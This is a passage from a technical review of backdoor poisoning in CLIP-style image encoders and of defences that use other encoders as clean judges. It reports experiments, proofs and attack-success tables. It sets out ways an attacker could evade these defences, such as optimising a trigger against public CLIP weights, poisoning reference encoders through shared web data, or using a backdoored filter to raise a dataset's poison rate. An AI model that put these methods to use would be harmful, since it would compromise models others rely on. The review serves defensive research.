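Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when CLIP itself has a backdoor. They used a simple fixed patch as the trigger and tried three cases:

| Backdoor in CLIP | Clean accuracy | ASR, trigger in the dataset | ASR, trigger in CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different trigger | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same trigger, different target | 92.3% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Same trigger, same target | 92.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

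In the first case, CLIP has no backdoor triggered by the yellow square, so it still recognises the dog, which doesn't match the false label. In the second, CLIP might classify the dog as a ship. CGD still flags the image because the label "airplane" doesn't match, but CLIP then supplies "ship" as the new answer. That may be why a trace of CLIP's own backdoor appeared in the classifier.

CLIP predicts the attacker's label only in the last case. If it gives "airplane" a probability of 0.99, its score for the photo drops from 6.2 to 0.01, and the photo looks correctly labelled. CGD still flags the photo because of the classifier's score. For fixed triggers, that score alone had left an ASR of 1.0%, so this test didn't need a clean CLIP to find the poison.

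A harder test would give CLIP the same backdoor as the dataset, with a trigger that varies by image. Sorting by the classifier's score alone left an ASR of 57.7% for such attacks, even though CLIP's outputs for the suspicious images were apparently still clean. A backdoored CLIP would produce the attacker's chosen outputs for those images, so the ASR could be higher. Xu and colleagues didn't run this test, and their three results don't show that CGD works in general when CLIP is backdoored.

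Xu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee doesn't cover a CLIP model that shares the attacker's trigger and target either. Let $\alpha$ be the expected share of mislabelled poisoned images that fall outside CLIP's top 10%. They prove that, among $n$ such images, CGD flags a share of at least $1-\alpha-\varepsilon$, except with probability at most $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. For 2,500 images and a margin $\varepsilon$ of 3 percentage points, that probability is about 1%. With a CLIP model that shares the backdoor, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the guaranteed share is close to zero.

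The proof also requires both scores to be independent of the images being scored. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation violates this condition, because the suspect classifier scores images it trained on. A CLIP model that had trained on the same poisoned web images would also violate it.

### When the judge's own backdoor matters

A pretrained encoder can serve as the clean reference even if it has a backdoor of its own, as long as it doesn't respond to the trigger it is used to detect. Two attackers who choose their triggers separately are unlikely to pick the same one, which is a good reason to use an encoder even when nobody can prove from its behaviour that it is clean. However, this argument depends on the encoder being independent of the suspect model or data.

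A pretrained encoder can fail as a clean reference if its training data contains the same poison as the dataset it checks. Someone who plants pictures with yellow squares on the web may reach both. This could also happen by accident. A CLIP model trained on Conceptual Captions has learned to match the birthday-cake pictures with their repeated caption, so it would presumably rate the same pairs as matching in another dataset.

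A shared origin can have the same effect. EVA learned to reproduce the features of OpenAI's CLIP, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated encoders. AMDET's anchor model has this weakness when the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy of the anchor.

Adding more reference encoders helps only if they are independent. Suppose each of three encoders has a 1% chance of carrying a backdoor with a particular trigger. The probability that all three carry it is one in a million if those chances are independent, but it could be close to 1% if all three trained on the same poisoned web pages.

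An attacker who knows which encoder a defence uses as its clean reference doesn't have to poison that encoder to mislead the defence. Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP starts by optimising a patch that moves images towards "banana" in an unaltered CLIP. If an attacker put such a patch on training images falsely labelled "banana", CLIP would rate the label as a better match and CGD's first score would drop. OpenAI's weights are public, so anyone can prepare the patch in advance.

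Xu and colleagues tested two attacks designed with knowledge of CGD, but neither optimised a trigger against CLIP. The first mixed features from two classes in each image and labelled the result as a third. CLIP's predictions were split between the two real classes, but it still rated the third as unlikely, and the ASR after the defence was at most 1.2%. The second used a weaker, less regular trigger to raise the suspect classifier's score, and the ASR after the defence was at most 2.4%.

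A copy of CLIP from 2021 can't have learned a trigger that someone first put on the web in 2024, and a hash that matches the original release shows that nobody has altered the copy since. But an attacker can still search an old copy for weaknesses.

### Comparing encoders with one another

Chen and colleagues base the Platonic Defense, which checks each image as it arrives, on the argument from independence. It also draws on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large encoders trained separately come to represent images in compatible ways. The researchers measured substantial agreement between trained encoders of several types about which images resemble each other, but almost none between untrained copies of the same networks.

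The user passes each image through the suspect encoder and through trusted reference encoders. The default references are DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and the image encoder of SigLIP 2, a newer version of SigLIP. A separate network is trained on ordinary ImageNet photos to distinguish embeddings of the same photo from embeddings of different photos. If the suspect encoder embeds a triggered dog photo as a truck but the references embed it as a dog, this network gives the combination a high score.

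The user can reject the image or repair its embedding. To repair it, Chen and colleagues train a network to recover ordinary embeddings from noisy copies, using the references. The network then moves a triggered photo's embedding towards one that fits what the references show.

Let $S$ be the suspect encoder's embedding and $R$ the references' embeddings. The ideal score is $E=-\log p(S\mid R)$, up to a term that depends only on $R$. Chen and colleagues prove that

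$$\operatorname{mean}_{\text{different photos}} E-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{same photo}} E\;\ge\; I(S;R)$$

where $I(S;R)$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much the reference embeddings reveal about the suspect one. For example, take two encoders that output only "dog" or "truck", each half the time, and agree on 90% of photos. An agreement scores $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$ and a disagreement $-\log 0.1 = 2.303$. The average is 0.325 when both encoders see the same photo. For unrelated photos they agree only half the time, so the average is 1.204. The gap is 0.879, well above the mutual information of 0.368.

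The proof compares matched embeddings with embeddings of *random* other photos, but an attacker chooses the target. A trigger that makes an encoder embed one breed of dog as a similar breed would produce a much smaller mismatch than one that makes it embed a dog as a truck. The proof also doesn't apply if the references share the backdoor, because all the encoders would then embed the dog as a truck and the network would detect no disagreement.

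Chen and colleagues altered encoders that had already been trained. Across seven attacks on an image-only encoder, the repair cut the average ASR from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%. Across two attacks on CLIP, it cut the ASR from about 99% to zero. Accuracy on triggered images was then 54.8%, compared with 64.0% on ordinary images.

A user with two good encoders they trust could use those and discard the suspect one. The method makes more sense when the suspect encoder can do something the references can't, such as reading medical scans, but the references are then less useful for checking whether its embeddings are right. CLIP had the same problem with house numbers. The main experiments use ImageNet, where the references are strong, so they don't test the case where a user most needs the suspect encoder.

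Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when an attacker compromises some of the references. This test used four, adding AIMv2 (an encoder that learned by generating its training data) and VLM2Vec (which takes embeddings from a chat model):

| Compromised references | Accuracy on triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 32.4% | 25.7% |
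| DINOv2 and AIMv2 | 49.1% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | 4.1% | 70.3% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 34.3% | 3.9% |
| All four | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Compromising SigLIP 2 alone helped the attacker more than compromising the other three reference encoders together, so the repair doesn't work like a majority vote. Every combination of compromised encoders that included SigLIP 2 had an ASR of at least 25.7%. The suspect encoder in this test appears to have been CLIP. Like CLIP, SigLIP 2 learned from captioned images, so its embeddings are probably the best guide to CLIP's, and the repair network learned to rely on them. If so, the most useful reference is also the one most likely to have trained on the same kind of poisoned data as the suspect.

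The references in this test probably don't contain real backdoors. A backdoored encoder should still work normally on clean images, but clean accuracy fell from 62.5% to zero when all four references were compromised. Chen and colleagues describe a compromised reference as one that "receives the backdoored image", which suggests that they gave it altered images throughout. The results therefore show how much damage a compromised reference does, but not how difficult it would be to plant the same backdoor in several encoders.

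### Filters that choose the next encoder's training data

Dataset builders use CLIP to filter data at a much larger scale. LAION's builders scored pairs of web images and captions with OpenAI's CLIP and kept those whose similarity passed a cut-off. EVA-CLIP and many OpenCLIP models were then trained on these pairs. OpenAI's CLIP has therefore influenced encoders that share none of its weights, including the LAION-2B model that Xu and colleagues used as a judge.

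Even a clean filter of this kind will keep a real basketball picture with a trigger in the corner, because the caption fits. It also can't stop split-view poisoning, since an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the picture after LAION has scored the original. Downloaders would have to score every picture again to notice the replacement.

A filter with a backdoor could make the poisoning worse by raising the poison rate. Suppose an attacker plants 100 triggered pictures with false basketball captions among 10 million candidate pairs, a poison rate of 0.001%. A clean CLIP filter would give most of these pairs low similarity scores and discard them, but one with the same backdoor would score them as good matches. If it kept all 100 but only a tenth of the ordinary pairs, the poison rate would rise to 0.01%, the rate at which Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked on half of the triggered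 images. The attacker wouldn't need any contact with the people who train the next encoder.

No published experiment seems to have tested this whole chain, but SafeCLIP's trials support its first step. SafeCLIP chooses safe pairs with an encoder that is learning from the poisoned data, and it accepted more poisoned pairs after a second slow pass over the data. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* describes an earlier defence that used a separate, clean CLIP to discard mismatched pairs before fine-tuning, but reports that this doesn't carry over to pretraining.

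Researchers could test the rest of the chain on Conceptual Captions. They would train one CLIP model on clean pairs and another on poisoned pairs, use each to filter a fresh dataset containing the same kind of poison, and train a new encoder on each filtered set. At about 100 GPU-hours per run, the four training runs would take at most 400 GPU-hours. If only the encoder trained on the set filtered by the poisoned model learned the backdoor, the backdoor would have passed from that model to the new encoder through filtering.

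A filter can also look for patterns across the whole dataset instead of judging each pair alone. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, argue that a small set of poisoned pairs has to push training repeatedly in the same direction, even if every pair looks plausible. Their filter measures six signs of this with fixed public encoders. One of them, for a pair with image $x_i$ and caption $y_i$, is

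$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in \mathcal N(i)} s\big(g(y_i),g(y_j)\big)$$

where $\mathcal N(i)$ contains the $k$ images most similar to $x_i$ and $g$ is the text encoder. A dog photo with a basketball caption will have other dogs as its neighbours, so its caption won't resemble theirs and the value will be low. TraceGuard also looks for phrases that recur across the dataset, and checks whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. It then compares several rankings based on the six measures and decides from their agreement how many pairs to remove.

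Over 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the remaining data, the attack's success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups. Li and colleagues also report that some attacks designed against TraceGuard evaded it, and that it discarded harmless pairs from datasets with no poison.

Some of these measures work only if the public encoders are clean relative to the trigger. If the image encoder has the attacker's backdoor, the triggered dog's nearest neighbours will be basketball pictures, their captions will match its own, and the pair will look normal. Counting repeated phrases doesn't need an encoder, so that measure would still work, although unpoisoned captions repeat phrases too and an attacker can vary the wording.
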